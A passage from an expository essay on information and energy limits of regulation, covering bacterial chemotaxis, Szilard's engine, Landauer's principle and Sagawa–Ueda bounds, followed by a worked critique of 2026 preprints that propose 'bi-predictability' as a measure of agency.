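Cells face the same problem when they regulate the number of molecules of a protein. The molecules are made and broken down at random, and so are the signalling molecules that control these processes. In *Fundamental limits on the suppression of molecular fluctuations* (2010), Lestas, Vinnicombe and Paulsson used control theory, information theory and chemistry to calculate how steady the number can be. They found that the smallest possible standard deviation falls only with the fourth root of the number of signalling events, so halving the fluctuations takes 16 times as many events and a tenfold reduction takes 10,000 times as many. This bound is theoretical, but they cited data on regulatory genes that cells transcribe tens of thousands of times per cell cycle, which suggests that some cells do use very large numbers of signals.

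A more direct measurement comes from the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which swims towards higher concentrations of certain chemicals, a behaviour called chemotaxis. It alternates between straight runs and tumbles that turn it in a random direction. When the concentration rises, it tends to tumble later, so on average it drifts up the gradient. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues asked how much information the bacterium needs to do this.

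The bacterium creates its own signal by swimming, so mutual information is misleading here for the same reason as with the blind controller. Even a cell that ignored the chemical would have a positive mutual information between its movements and the changes in concentration that it meets. Mattingly and colleagues therefore counted only the transfer entropy from signal to behaviour. They derived an upper limit on the drift speed, as a fraction of the speed during a run:

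drift speed / run speed ≤ F × √(ln 2 × I / 12D)

Here, I is the information rate in bits per second, D describes how quickly a cell loses its direction during a run, and F depends on the cell's pattern of runs and tumbles. For a typical cell, F was 0.531. Doubling the speed takes at least four times the information, the same square-root relation as in the earlier limit on expected utility. In principle, 0.01 bits per second is enough to climb at about 6 per cent of the run speed. Knowing before every tumble whether the concentration is rising would take about 1 bit per second.

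To measure the actual rate, the researchers first tracked freely swimming cells to see what signals a cell normally meets. They then fixed other cells in place and used fluorescent proteins to follow the activity of the enzymes that receive signals from the cell's sensors. They measured the response to ten small increases and ten small decreases in concentration in 442 cells, and the random fluctuations at a constant concentration in 262 cells. A fixed cell can't change the concentration around it, so its behaviour couldn't affect the signal.

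Together, these measurements gave a rate of 0.22 bits per second multiplied by the square of the gradient's steepness, which is the relative change in concentration per millimetre. The rate is about 0.002 bits per second at a steepness of 0.1 per millimetre, and about 0.035 at 0.4. The researchers also tracked cells climbing real gradients in this range, for over 100,000 seconds of swimming in each. The cells drifted at about 66 per cent of the highest speed possible with the information they had. Because that highest speed is proportional to the square root of the information rate, an ideal cell could have reached the same speed as the real cells with about 44 per cent of the information.

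The 66 per cent figure relies on a model in which cells can only run and tumble, and on combining measurements from swimming and fixed cells. The task also differs from balancing a stick, which falls if the flow of information drops below the data-rate minimum. A bacterium with less information climbs the gradient more slowly, so no fixed rate separates success from failure.

The cells use information efficiently but collect much less of it than they could. Berg and Purcell argued that bacteria sense chemicals nearly as well as physics permits, given that molecules reach the cell at random. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, calculated that physical limit and compared it with new measurements at three concentrations of the amino acid aspartate. In shallow gradients, the cells encoded at most about 1.4 per cent of the available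 information. The share rose to about 10 per cent in a gradient of 0.4 per millimetre, mainly because a perfect sensor gains little from a steeper gradient once the signal is clear.

Most of the loss comes from noise in the cell's signalling. In a shallow gradient, a cell that encoded a hundred times as much information could climb up to ten times as fast, if the square-root relation held that far. Mattingly and colleagues do not settle which constraint inside the cell prevents this.

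## Whether the information has a price in energy

The bounds so far set the minimum information a regulator needs, but not the energy it must use. Any energy requirement has to come from physics, and the simplest case is the single-molecule engine that the physicist Leo Szilard described in 1929.

### Szilard's engine

The engine is a box that contains one gas molecule, in surroundings at temperature T. Each cycle has four steps:

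1. Slide a partition into the middle of the box. The molecule is now in the left or the right half, with equal probability.
2. Measure which half it is in.
3. Attach a weight to the partition, so that the molecule lifts the weight as it pushes the partition towards the empty half.
4. When the partition reaches the end wall, take it out. The molecule has the whole box again.

The volume available to the molecule doubles at constant temperature T, which yields kT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The energy comes from the surroundings as heat. Without the measurement, nobody would know which side to attach the weight to.

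A sensor that errs one time in ten supplies 0.531 bits, and the most work it allows is 0.531 × kT ln 2. To extract this much work, the regulator must stop the partition when the half the sensor indicated has grown to 90 per cent of the box. Moving the partition all the way would compress the molecule into zero volume whenever the sensor was wrong. If the sensor was right, the molecule does work of kT ln 1.8. If it was wrong, the partition squeezes the molecule from half the box into a tenth of it, which uses kT ln 5. The average gain is 0.368 kT, which equals the limit.

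### Landauer's principle

The second law of thermodynamics forbids a process whose only effect is to turn heat from a single source into work. The engine does turn such heat into work, but it also leaves a record of the measurement in the regulator's memory. In 1961, Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a random bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. Erasure turns both 0 and 1 into 0, but the microscopic laws are reversible, so the difference between the two starting states has to survive somewhere else, usually as heat in the surroundings. Clearing the memory for the next cycle therefore uses at least as much work as the engine gained.

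In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett explains why the measurement itself need not dissipate energy. Copying a bit into a blank memory is reversible, so a slow enough mechanism can do it with arbitrarily little dissipation. The same operation in reverse clears one of two copies that are known to be identical. Before the partition moves, the regulator could therefore clear its memory just as efficiently by comparing it with the molecule. Once the partition has moved and the molecule has expanded into the whole box, the regulator's action has destroyed the match between the record and the world. The regulator can then clear the record only by erasing it, which must dissipate energy.

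John Earman and John Norton described a regulator that seems to avoid erasure. It runs one program if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right, and the second program ends by changing a known R in the memory to L. Each program is reversible on its own. Bennett replies that both programs return to the same starting instruction, and that merging two paths is as irreversible as erasing a bit. He sees more merit in their other objection, that Landauer's principle isn't independent of the second law and so can't explain why the law holds. That objection matters less here, because erasure still requires energy even if the requirement follows from the second law.

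### Measurement or erasure

Measurement can also require energy. Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, considered a memory made of a particle in a box with two compartments, one for 0 (the blank state) and one for 1. If the compartments differ in size, the energy requirements are as follows, in units of kT ln 2 per random bit.

| Share of the box that stands for 0 | Work to measure | Work to erase | Total |
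|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4/5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 16/17 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

If the compartment for 0 is large, recording a 1 squeezes the particle into a small space, and erasure lets it expand again. Sagawa and Ueda proved that neither step has a minimum energy requirement of its own, but that together they use at least kT ln 2 of energy for each bit of mutual information between the system and the memory.

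Sagawa and Ueda's result removes much of the reason for a long dispute over whether the thermodynamic cost lies in measurement or erasure, because on their account the answer depends on how the memory is built. *Temperature as Joules per Bit* (2024) says Landauer was right to place the cost in erasure, while *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) places it in measurement. *Information erasure without an energy cost* (2010) argues that the minimum energy needed for erasure is zero. Bennett also notes that the entropy can disorder something else in the environment instead of leaving as heat. Strictly, then, the cost is in entropy, and it becomes an energy cost when a heat bath has to absorb that entropy.

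### The Sagawa–Ueda bound

The general limit on work under feedback comes from Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*. For a system at a single temperature it is

W ≤ −ΔF + (kT ln 2) × I

W is the work the regulator extracts, and I is the information, in bits, that the regulator gains by measuring the system. ΔF is the change in the system's free energy, the part of its energy that can do work. Szilard's engine returns to its starting state after each cycle, so ΔF is zero, and the engine meets the bound exactly.

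This bound has the same form as the Touchette–Lloyd inequality, ΔH ≤ B + I(X;A). Each has one term for what is possible without a measurement and another for the information. The proofs share their central steps. Sagawa and Ueda first show that the combined entropy of the system and its heat baths can fall by at most I. This is essentially Ashby's argument in quantum notation, with a blind baseline of zero because each action only relabels the microscopic states.

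Getting from entropy to work requires physical assumptions. The system and its baths must be isolated from everything except the regulator and outside mechanical forces. They must start in thermal equilibrium, evolve by the reversible laws of quantum mechanics, and end in equilibrium, at least to a macroscopic observer. *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) claims to dispense with some of Sagawa and Ueda's assumptions, including that the feedback is perfectly reversible. Touchette and Lloyd stress that their theorem doesn't rely on physical principles. It therefore applies even to choosing an umbrella according to the weather, a problem that involves no temperature or free energy. To derive a similar limit on heat, (kT ln 2) × (B + I), they have to add Clausius's law, which relates entropy to heat.

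One bit of information yields at most kT ln 2 of work. Leighton and colleagues analysed an engine in which a laser trap lifts a microscopic bead by exploiting its random thermal motion. For the experimental settings they use, their formula implies that running at half the maximum power takes at least 2.3 times as much information as the second law alone requires. Running at 90 per cent of the maximum takes 12.5 times as much, and reaching the maximum would require an unlimited rate of information.

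### Memory that does not help prediction

Szilard's regulator measures once and then acts, whereas a molecular sensor in a cell responds to a signal that keeps changing. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, calculated the energy such a system wastes. Let s be its state, x the present value of the signal and x′ the next value. When the signal changes, the system has not yet had time to respond, and the work irretrievably lost at that moment is on average

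(kT ln 2) × [I(s;x) − I(s;x′)]

The state stays the same while the signal changes, so the work done on the system equals the change in its average energy. The system's free energy is its average energy minus (kT ln 2) × H(s|x). Subtracting the change in free energy from the work cancels the average-energy terms and leaves (kT ln 2) × [H(s|x′) − H(s|x)], which is the expression above.

I(s;x) is the system's memory of the present signal, and I(s;x′) is the part of it that helps predict the next one. Still and colleagues call the difference "nostalgia". Suppose the signal has two equally common values and stays the same from one step to the next 90% of the time. A molecule that tracks it almost perfectly stores about 1 bit, of which 0.531 bits are predictive. The other 0.469 bits are nostalgia, which corresponds to 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of wasted energy at every step. Nostalgia would rise to the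 full bit if each value were independent of the last, and fall to zero if the signal never changed.

The system can lose more energy while it settles after each change, so nostalgia gives only a minimum for the total energy lost. This reasoning assumes that settling lowers the free energy, as *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) points out. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, found in simple models that the total loss equals this minimum when the signal changes very slowly.

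Under this result, a system must dissipate energy for the information it holds, but only for the part that doesn't help with prediction, called nostalgia. The result gives no energetic reason to prefer prediction over having no memory, since a system that stores nothing has no nostalgia. It also assumes that the system doesn't influence the signal, so it doesn't apply to most regulators.

### Agents that influence what they perceive

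Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, dropped that assumption. In the older tape model, an agent reads a symbol, writes another in its place and moves on to the next, and what it writes has no effect on what it reads later. In a percept–action loop, the environment receives each action and returns the next percept, which may depend on everything the agent has done so far. The most work an agent can extract per round, on average and in units of kT ln 2, is

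H(A|M) − H(S|M)

where A is the action, S the percept that follows and M the agent's memory. A predictable percept is a resource, like a molecule in a known half of the box, and the agent gets work from it by replacing it with a random action.

On a tape, both terms can reach their most favourable values at once. Suppose the symbol 1 is always followed by 0, while 0 is followed by either symbol with equal probability. An agent that remembers the last symbol can extract 1/3 of a unit per round, while an agent without memory can extract only 0.08. Predicting the next symbol therefore lets an agent extract more, as in the work of Still and colleagues.

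In a loop, remembering an action helps to predict its result, but the action is then no longer random relative to the memory. Fiderer and colleagues prove that this matters using a simple environment in which action 0 always produces percept 0, and action 1 produces percept 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Agent | Uncertainty about the action, bits | Uncertainty about the percept, bits | Most work per round |
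|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses 0 with probability 0.71, remembers the choice | 0 | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| Always chooses 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses at random with equal odds, forgets the choice | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Chooses 0 with probability 0.71, forgets the choice | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

No agent, however large its memory, can extract work more efficiently than the last one. It predicts its percepts worse than the otherwise identical agent that remembers, but it extracts work, while the agent that remembers has to supply work. In this environment, an agent can't be both the best predictor and the most efficient at extracting work.

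Szilard's engine is a special case of the loop. The environment returns the box unchanged, together with a measurement result that the agent can read but not alter. The agent can use this result to extract up to kT ln 2 of work per bit, but can extract none without it. The energy needed to provide the record comes from the environment.

These limits assume ideal, slow processes at a constant temperature and symbols that all have the same energy. The agents' only goal is to extract work, and Fiderer and colleagues leave other goals to later research. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes a budget in which total entropy production limits both the information an agent takes in and the information it uses for control. The paper presents this limit as an expectation for a simplified case and does not prove it.

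### The size of the cost

Balancing a one-metre stick takes at least 4.5 bits of information per second. If the regulator erases all of them at room temperature, it needs at least 1.3 × 10⁻²⁰ watts.

Cells power most of their work with a molecule called ATP. According to figures from Still and colleagues, each ATP molecule releases about 500 millielectronvolts (8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules), which is enough to erase 28 bits. Bacterial chemotaxis uses only around 0.01 bits per second, so one ATP molecule could supply the Landauer minimum for about 46 minutes of navigation. A signalling system that used just one ATP molecule per second would use about 2,800 times the minimum. Some molecular machines come much closer to it. Fiderer and colleagues cite an estimate that ribosomes, which assemble proteins, decode genetic instructions using energy within a factor of ten of Landauer's bound, far closer than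 the most advanced supercomputers come.

Bennett says that almost all practical data processing uses macroscopic equipment and dissipates far more than the Landauer minimum. As a rough example, suppose a circuit stores a bit by charging a one-femtofarad capacitor to one volt. The stored energy is 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 170,000 times the minimum, and an ordinary circuit turns it into heat when it discharges the capacitor. The electricity use of such a device depends on its hardware, and the number of bits its actions must carry is almost no help in predicting it.

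### What the energy pays for

The same minimum applies to regulators that use no information. Touchette and Lloyd claim in a 2000 letter that if a blind controller lowers a system's entropy by ΔH, the entropy of the controller and the environment must rise by at least ΔH. For example, pressing the reset button on the switch erases a random bit, so at room temperature it releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A regulator that uses information can read the switch and flip it when necessary with almost no energy, but it then has a random bit in its memory, and erasing that bit releases the same minimum heat.

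A record of the switch's state can sometimes remove the minimum energy requirement. Suppose whoever tossed the coin that set the switch also wrote down the result. The regulator can copy the note, use the copy to set the switch to 0, and then clear the copy by comparing it with the note. Each step is reversible, so the process has no minimum energy requirement, even though the regulator's action carried a full bit of information about the switch.

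Physics therefore implies that it takes energy to remove entropy that no other record accounts for and to keep memory that doesn't help prediction. It does not imply that letting actions depend on observations always takes energy, so the cost claimed in the 2026 preprints on bi-predictability needs a separate argument.

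## Bi-predictability and the claimed informational cost of agency

The preprints' argument is about predictability, not energy. Wael Hafez of Semarx Research, a company in Virginia, wrote both with several co-authors. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, from February 2026, introduces bi-predictability, a measure of how well the two sides of an interaction predict each other. *The Informational Cost of Agency* followed in March and explains why agents should score low on this measure. *Bi-Predictability* (Hafez and Nazeri, 2026) also proposes it as a signal for monitoring conversations with language models.

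### The definition and the ceiling of one half

For a system that nobody acts on, such as a swinging pendulum, bi-predictability is the mutual information between successive states, divided by the sum of their entropies:

P = I(S;S′) / [H(S) + H(S′)]

If each state determines both the next state and the previous one, the mutual information equals each of the two entropies, so P is one half. If successive states are independent, P is zero.

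When there is an agent, its action joins the state on the predicting side, as in the formula given earlier:

P = I(S,A;S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

By the chain rule, the numerator is I(S;S′) + I(A;S′|S). The first term is the information the state alone gives about the outcome, and the second is what the action adds once the state is known.

The proof that P can't exceed one half takes three steps:

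1. The numerator can't exceed H(S′), because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either side.
2. For the same reason it can't exceed H(S,A), which is at most H(S) + H(A).
3. The two limits, H(S′) and H(S) + H(A), add up to the denominator. The smaller of two numbers is at most half their sum, so the numerator is at most half the denominator.

This proof is correct, and it holds for any three discrete variables, whatever they represent.

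In quantum mechanics, the upper bound on P is 1. The February preprint's example is a Bell pair, two particles entangled so that each one alone is completely random, with an entropy of 1 bit, while the state of the pair is fully known and has an entropy of 0. The quantum mutual information is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits, so P = 2/(1 + 1) = 1. Classical variables can't reach this value because their joint entropy is never lower than the entropy of either variable alone. The example has no direct bearing on agents, since it contains no action and describes two particles at one moment, whereas S′ normally comes after S.

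### Choice, effect and asymmetry

According to *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, a system has agency if its actions meet three conditions:

- **Choice:** H(A|S) > 0, so the state does not fully determine the action.
- **Effect:** I(A;S′|S) > 0, so the action helps to predict the outcome even for someone who knows the state.
- **Asymmetry:** D ≠ 0, where D = H(S′|S,A) − H(S,A|S′).

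D compares forward uncertainty, H(S′|S,A), with backward uncertainty, H(S,A|S′). Forward uncertainty is what remains unknown about the outcome once the state and action are known. Backward uncertainty is what remains unknown about the state and action once the outcome is known. The preprint treats choice and effect as the structure of agency, and asymmetry as a sign that something is intervening.

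Besides having agency, an intelligent system must learn, monitor its own P, and change what it can observe or do when P deteriorates. Hafez and his co-authors conclude that current AI systems have agency but not intelligence, partly because none of them computes P from its own interactions. This conclusion follows almost directly from their definition of intelligence, which requires a system to monitor P.

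The two preprints give different reasons why agency should lower P. The February preprint, *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, attributes the reduction to the internal degrees of freedom that an action adds, so the ceiling of one half still applies in principle but can't be reached in practice. *The Informational Cost of Agency*, from March, describes the reduction as an unavoidable result of acting on observations rather than at random. The abstract of a revised version of the February preprint also attributes the reduction to responsive action.

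The entropy of an agent's action is H(A) = H(A|S) + I(S;A), where H(A|S) is the agent's freedom and I(S;A) is its dependence on what it observes. If the action's entropy is fixed at one bit, the agent can gain freedom only by depending less on what it observes.

### What P leaves out

Neither the February nor the March preprint contains the algebra and examples that follow, but anyone can check them from the definitions. Write M for the numerator, I(S,A;S′). Then:

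1. H(S′) = M + H(S′|S,A)
2. H(S,A) = M + H(S,A|S′)
3. H(S) + H(A) = H(S,A) + I(S;A)

Substituting these into the denominator gives

P = M / [2M + H(S′|S,A) + H(S,A|S′) + I(S;A)]

The three terms after 2M can't be negative, which proves the ceiling again. P reaches one half only if all three are zero and M is positive. (In quantum mechanics, the forward and backward uncertainties can be negative. Each is −1 bit for the Bell pair, which is how its P gets past one half.)

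The forward and backward uncertainties already appear in the February preprint, where both must be zero at the ceiling. The last term, I(S;A), is the alleged cost of agency. The March claim is therefore partly right, because P is strictly below one half if the action carries any information about the state. But six small systems show that this doesn't make I(S;A) a cost of agency. All figures except P are in bits.

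| System | M | Forward uncertainty | Backward uncertainty | I(S;A) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, no action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Pendulum, with a copy of its state labelled "action" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pendulum, with an unrelated coin toss labelled "action" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Two switches, one set by a coin and one by the agent | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Gate set at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1/6 |
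| Gate set to match the ball | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The pendulum is idealized, and an observer records it only as "left" or "right". It is equally likely to start on either side and is always on the other side at the next reading. Suppose the observer copies each reading into a second column labeled "action". The copy does not affect anything, and the system fails all three conditions for agency. P still falls from one half to one third, entirely because of I(S;A), so a low P is not a sign of agency.

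If the second column contains unrelated coin tosses instead, P is again one third. This time backward uncertainty lowers P, because the pendulum's next position gives no information about the coin. An "action" fully determined by the state therefore lowers P as much as a completely random one.

In the fourth system, a coin sets one switch and the agent independently sets a second, with equal odds. The outcome is the position of both switches, so S′ = (S,A). The agent has a choice and its choice affects the outcome, but P is one half, so action alone doesn't lower P.

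The two switches are a counterexample unless asymmetry is part of the definition of agency. Hafez and his co-authors could reply that the switches fail this condition, since their forward and backward uncertainties are both zero. But any system at the ceiling of one half fails it for the same reason, so the condition keeps agents below one half by definition, whether or not their actions depend on what they observe.

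Dependence can even raise P, as the gate example shows. A ball arrives in the left or right lane with equal probability, and an operator sets a gate to the left or right. If the gate matches the lane, the ball stays in its lane. Otherwise, it bounces into either lane at random. P is one sixth if the operator sets the gate by tossing a coin, and one third if the operator always matches the gate to the ball's lane. If the gate never moves, P is 0.17, slightly higher than with the coin toss.

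The entropies in the denominator add up to 3 bits for both the coin-tosser and the operator who watches. Dependence uses one of those bits, as the March preprint says. But the forward and backward uncertainties fall by a total of two bits, so the shared predictability doubles.

### Loops that repeat

The two switches can't serve as a model of a process that goes on indefinitely. The outcome has twice the entropy of the state, so if each outcome became the next state, the agent would need a new switch at every step. Many real loops settle into a steady pattern in which S and S′ have the same distribution. H(S′) then equals H(S), M can't exceed it, and the ceiling becomes

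P ≤ 1 / [2 + H(A)/H(S)]

This supports an agency penalty better than either preprint does. In a steady loop, any variation in the action keeps P below one half, and if the action has as much entropy as the state, P can't exceed one third. But this ceiling depends on the action's total entropy, regardless of how much comes from dependence on the state and how much from chance. The formula applies equally to a column of copied values that has no effect on the environment.

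The reduction can also be very small. Suppose an agent keeps a row of 100 binary digits. At each step it adds a digit at the front, which matches the one before it nine times in ten, and deletes the oldest digit from the back. The state is the row, the action is the added digit, and the outcome is the row afterwards.

The row has an entropy of 1 + 99 × 0.469 = 47.4 bits. The action has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.531 bits depend on the row and 0.469 bits are free. The agent meets all three conditions for agency, and its actions depend on what it observes. Its P is 47.4/95.9, or 0.495, which is higher than the 0.48 that the February preprint reports for a simulated pendulum with no agent.

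### Summed and joint entropies

The size of the ceiling, and the presence of I(S;A) in the formula, both result from a choice of denominator. H(S) + H(A) + H(S′) is roughly the number of bits an observer needs, per step, to store the records of states, actions and outcomes in three separately compressed files. Compressing the three records together takes only the joint entropy:

H(S,A,S′) = M + H(S′|S,A) + H(S,A|S′)

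The sum is larger by M + I(S;A), because separate files repeat whatever the records have in common.

The equation for P in *The Informational Cost of Agency* uses the sum. The caption of its first figure, which shows the three variables as overlapping circles, instead defines P as the shared information divided by the joint entropy. With that denominator, P would be

M / [M + H(S′|S,A) + H(S,A|S′)]

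The ceiling is then 1 instead of one half, and the alleged cost disappears from the formula. The pendulum scores 1 with or without the column of copies. The gate operator who matches the ball also scores 1, although his action depends completely on what he observes. An unrelated coin toss still halves the pendulum's score, because it creates backward uncertainty.

Dividing by the sum is legitimate. The February preprint notes that its denominator is larger than the numerator can ever be, and explains that P measures the yield relative to everything the system deploys. But its conclusion calls the trade-off between predictability and freedom of action a physical constraint. Recording an extra column of data can lower P without any physical change in the pendulum, so the formula alone can't establish a physical constraint.

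The same example casts doubt on the March preprint's claim that P remains meaningful when the scope of an interaction changes. Adding a redundant sensor or a second record of the same motor command can change P even if the agent behaves as before, depending on which variable includes the new record. Including a copy of the state in S adds no entropy and leaves P unchanged, but including it in A lowers P.

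### What asymmetry measures

The asymmetry D also has a simpler form. Each conditional entropy is the joint entropy of all three variables minus the entropy of the known ones, so

D = [H(S,A,S′) − H(S,A)] − [H(S,A,S′) − H(S′)] = H(S′) − H(S,A)

The joint entropy cancels, so D doesn't depend on how well the state and action predict the outcome. Suppose someone shuffles the outcomes in a long record of an interaction, so that each one is paired with a random state and action. The state and action then no longer predict the outcome, and M falls to practically zero. But H(S′) and H(S,A) haven't changed, so D is the same as before.

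*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* uses D to show whether predictability is lost in the environment's response or on the agent's side. The shuffled record shows that D can't do this on its own. Shuffling raises the forward and backward uncertainties by the same amount that M loses, so their difference, D, doesn't change.

In a steady loop, H(S′) equals H(S), and since H(S,A) = H(S) + H(A|S), the formula reduces to

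D = −H(A|S)

The asymmetry condition then repeats the choice condition. Every steady system without actions therefore also has D = 0, even one whose state is an independent coin toss at each step, so D = 0 is not evidence that a system is deterministic or predictable.

Outside a steady loop, asymmetry can appear without any agent. For example, the switch on a spring starts with 1 bit of entropy and ends with 0, so D = −1 even though nobody intervened.

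A negative D means that backward uncertainty is larger than forward uncertainty, which is how the February preprint interprets it. *The Informational Cost of Agency* defines D the same way but takes the negative values it reports to mean the opposite, that forward prediction leaves more uncertainty.

### Controllers without choice

A thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it always does the same thing at a given temperature, so H(A|S) is zero and it fails the choice condition. It also fails the effect condition, because I(A;S′|S) can't exceed H(A|S). The heating does warm the room, but someone who already knows the temperature learns nothing from hearing that the heating is on.

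The same applies to every deterministic feedback controller with S as its input, however sophisticated. The gate operator who watches the ball doesn't count as an agent, but his colleague who tosses a coin meets all three conditions. The February preprint attributes choice to language models because they pick their words partly at random. Under this definition, a model that always picked the most probable word would not count as an agent, even if it gave better answers.

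Using a less complete description for S can avoid this result. The preprint describes S both as the information an agent uses to act and as its observation. If an observer records only whether the room is above or below 18 degrees, the thermostat sometimes turns the heating on and sometimes off in the "above" category, so H(A|S) becomes positive. The thermostat now appears to have a choice, but only because the observer records the temperature less precisely. An animal's actions may likewise look free because the observer can't see everything that determines them. The choice condition therefore depends on the observer's knowledge as much as on the system.

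### Efficiency of coupling

Hafez and his co-authors don't claim that a low P means poor control. The February preprint says that P measures efficiency rather than the volume of shared information, and the March preprint says that the gap between an agent's P and one half "is not a performance limitation". The March preprint also contrasts P with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent could influence what it later observes, on the grounds that empowerment covers only one direction of the interaction.

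On this reading, P is the fraction of the recorded variation in states, actions and outcomes that the two sides share, so the regulator that cancels the coin can have perfect control and a P of zero. Neither preprint contains a theorem showing that the regulator would do better with a higher P.

The word "cost" is misleading for the same reason. I(S;A) is the same quantity as I(X;A) in the Touchette–Lloyd bound, where it limits how far a regulator can outperform the blind baseline. That information is in the denominator of P, but this doesn't mean the regulator has to give anything up to have it.

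P can still be useful for monitoring if the variables and the way of recording them stay fixed. If an agent's P has been steady for weeks and then drops, some part of the formula must have changed. The outcomes may have become harder to predict, different causes may have begun to produce the same outcome, or the actions may depend on the observations in a new way. This only requires comparing the agent with its own past, and it would work equally well if the ceiling were 1. Comparing an agent's P with a pendulum's is much harder to justify, because the result depends on what the observer chose to call an action.

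## What the measurements of bi-predictability show

Hafez and colleagues measured P in a simulated double pendulum, simulated running robots and conversations between language models. They expected P to stay near its ceiling of one half in the pendulum, which has no agent, and to fall below it in the other two systems. The results fit that pattern.

| System | Variables in P | P | D, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
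| Double pendulum | S, S′ | 0.48 | about 0 |
| Running robots | S, A, S′ | 0.33 ± 0.02 | −0.56 ± 0.22 |
| Conversations | S, A, S′ | 0.275 ± 0.029 | −3.10 ± 0.81 |

However, besides whether they contain an agent, the systems also differ in the number of variables, the time between readings, and the method of estimating the entropies.

### The double pendulum

A double pendulum is a pendulum with a second one hanging from its end, and its motion can be chaotic. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* simulates two batches of 300 double pendulums, with random starting positions and both equal and unequal weights. It records each one's two angles and two speeds a thousand times per second, sorts each of the four values into 16 bins, and estimates the entropies from windows of 300 consecutive readings, or 0.3 seconds of motion.

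P averaged 0.476 in one batch and 0.473 in the other. But P is bound to be high when readings are a thousandth of a second apart, because the pendulum rarely leaves its bins in that time. A cursor that jumps at random times, on average once every hundred readings, to a randomly chosen one of 16 cells also has a high P, 0.49. Successive readings of a chaotic pendulum taken once a minute would be almost independent, so P would be close to zero.

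D stayed within a thousandth of a bit of zero. The team took this as a sign that nothing was intervening, but D would be close to zero for almost any system measured this way. Without an action, D is just H(S′) − H(S), and the outcomes in a window are the same readings as the states, shifted by one, so the two lists share 299 of their 300 entries.

Some of the published figures also need correcting or explaining. The minimum P for the second batch is higher than its mean. The team concluded that chaos doesn't lower P, but the average Lyapunov exponents they give are −6.6 and −8.6. A negative exponent means small gaps between trajectories shrink. The largest exponent of a frictionless pendulum can't stay negative, so the table may list some other quantity, such as a logarithm.

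### The running robots

HalfCheetah is a standard simulated task in which a flat, two-legged robot learns to run forwards. At each step the agent receives 17 numbers about the robot's position and motion, and sets six torques. The team trained 21 agents, 11 with the SAC algorithm and 10 with PPO, then froze their policies and ran each agent for 50 episodes of 1,000 steps.

To estimate the entropies, they sorted every number into one of three bins, grouped the numbers by body part (front leg, back leg and torso), and combined the bins within each group into a single symbol. They again used 300-step windows, starting a new one every 50 steps.

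In a steady loop D equals −H(A|S), so the average D of −0.56 means that about 0.56 bits of uncertainty about the action remained once the binned observation was known. As with the thermostat whose temperature was recorded too coarsely, this uncertainty isn't necessarily freedom of choice, because the policy responds to exact numbers that the estimate sorts into only three bins.

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* and *The Informational Cost of Agency* interpret a negative D in opposite ways. This matters in practice because the team proposes to use the two uncertainties to tell whether a fault lies with the agent or its environment.

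### Whether one third is a sign of agency

The drop from one half to one third can occur without an agent, as the pendulum with a copied column showed. Variables that each have entropy H and determine one another share H bits. Their entropies add up to 2H for two variables and 3H for three, so the shared fraction is one half in the first case and one third in the second. The pendulum has two variables and the robots have three.

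A fairer comparison would use three variables on both sides. For example, the team could replay a recorded sequence of torques on the robot, so that its motors no longer responded to its observations. If agency lowers P, then P should be higher during the replay.

A blind agent can also produce the robots' figures. Suppose its environment shows three things:

- a dial that steps through four positions in turn (2 bits)
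- a fresh toss of a fair coin (1 bit)
- the agent's latest action, which it chooses by tossing a biased coin that lands heads 13 times in 100 (0.56 bits)

States and outcomes each have an entropy of 3.56 bits. The dial and the action are predictable, which gives 2.56 bits of shared information, so P = 2.56/(3.56 + 0.56 + 3.56) = 0.33. D is −0.56. But the agent's actions are independent of its observations, so I(S;A) is zero. The trained robots' actions do depend on what they observe, but neither P nor D shows how much of the gap between P and one half comes from that dependence.

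The short windows can also inflate the estimate of P. Entropy estimated from 300 readings can't exceed log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, even if the true entropy is far higher. Suppose the states, actions and outcomes are three unrelated streams, each with so many possible symbols that hardly any symbol occurs twice in a window. The true P is zero, but every estimated entropy, single or joint, is about 8.2 bits. The estimated mutual information is therefore 8.2 + 8.2 − 8.2 = 8.2 bits, and the estimated P is 8.2/24.6, or one third. With two unrelated streams, the estimate would be one half.

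The bias appears long before the windows reach that limit. These are approximate averages for three unrelated streams in windows of 300 readings, with all symbols equally common.

| Possible symbols in each stream | Estimated P | Estimated D, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | −1.6 |
| 10 | 0.18 | −3.1 |
| 30 | 0.31 | −3.1 |
| 100 | 0.33 | −1.8 |
| 480 | 0.33 | −0.55 |

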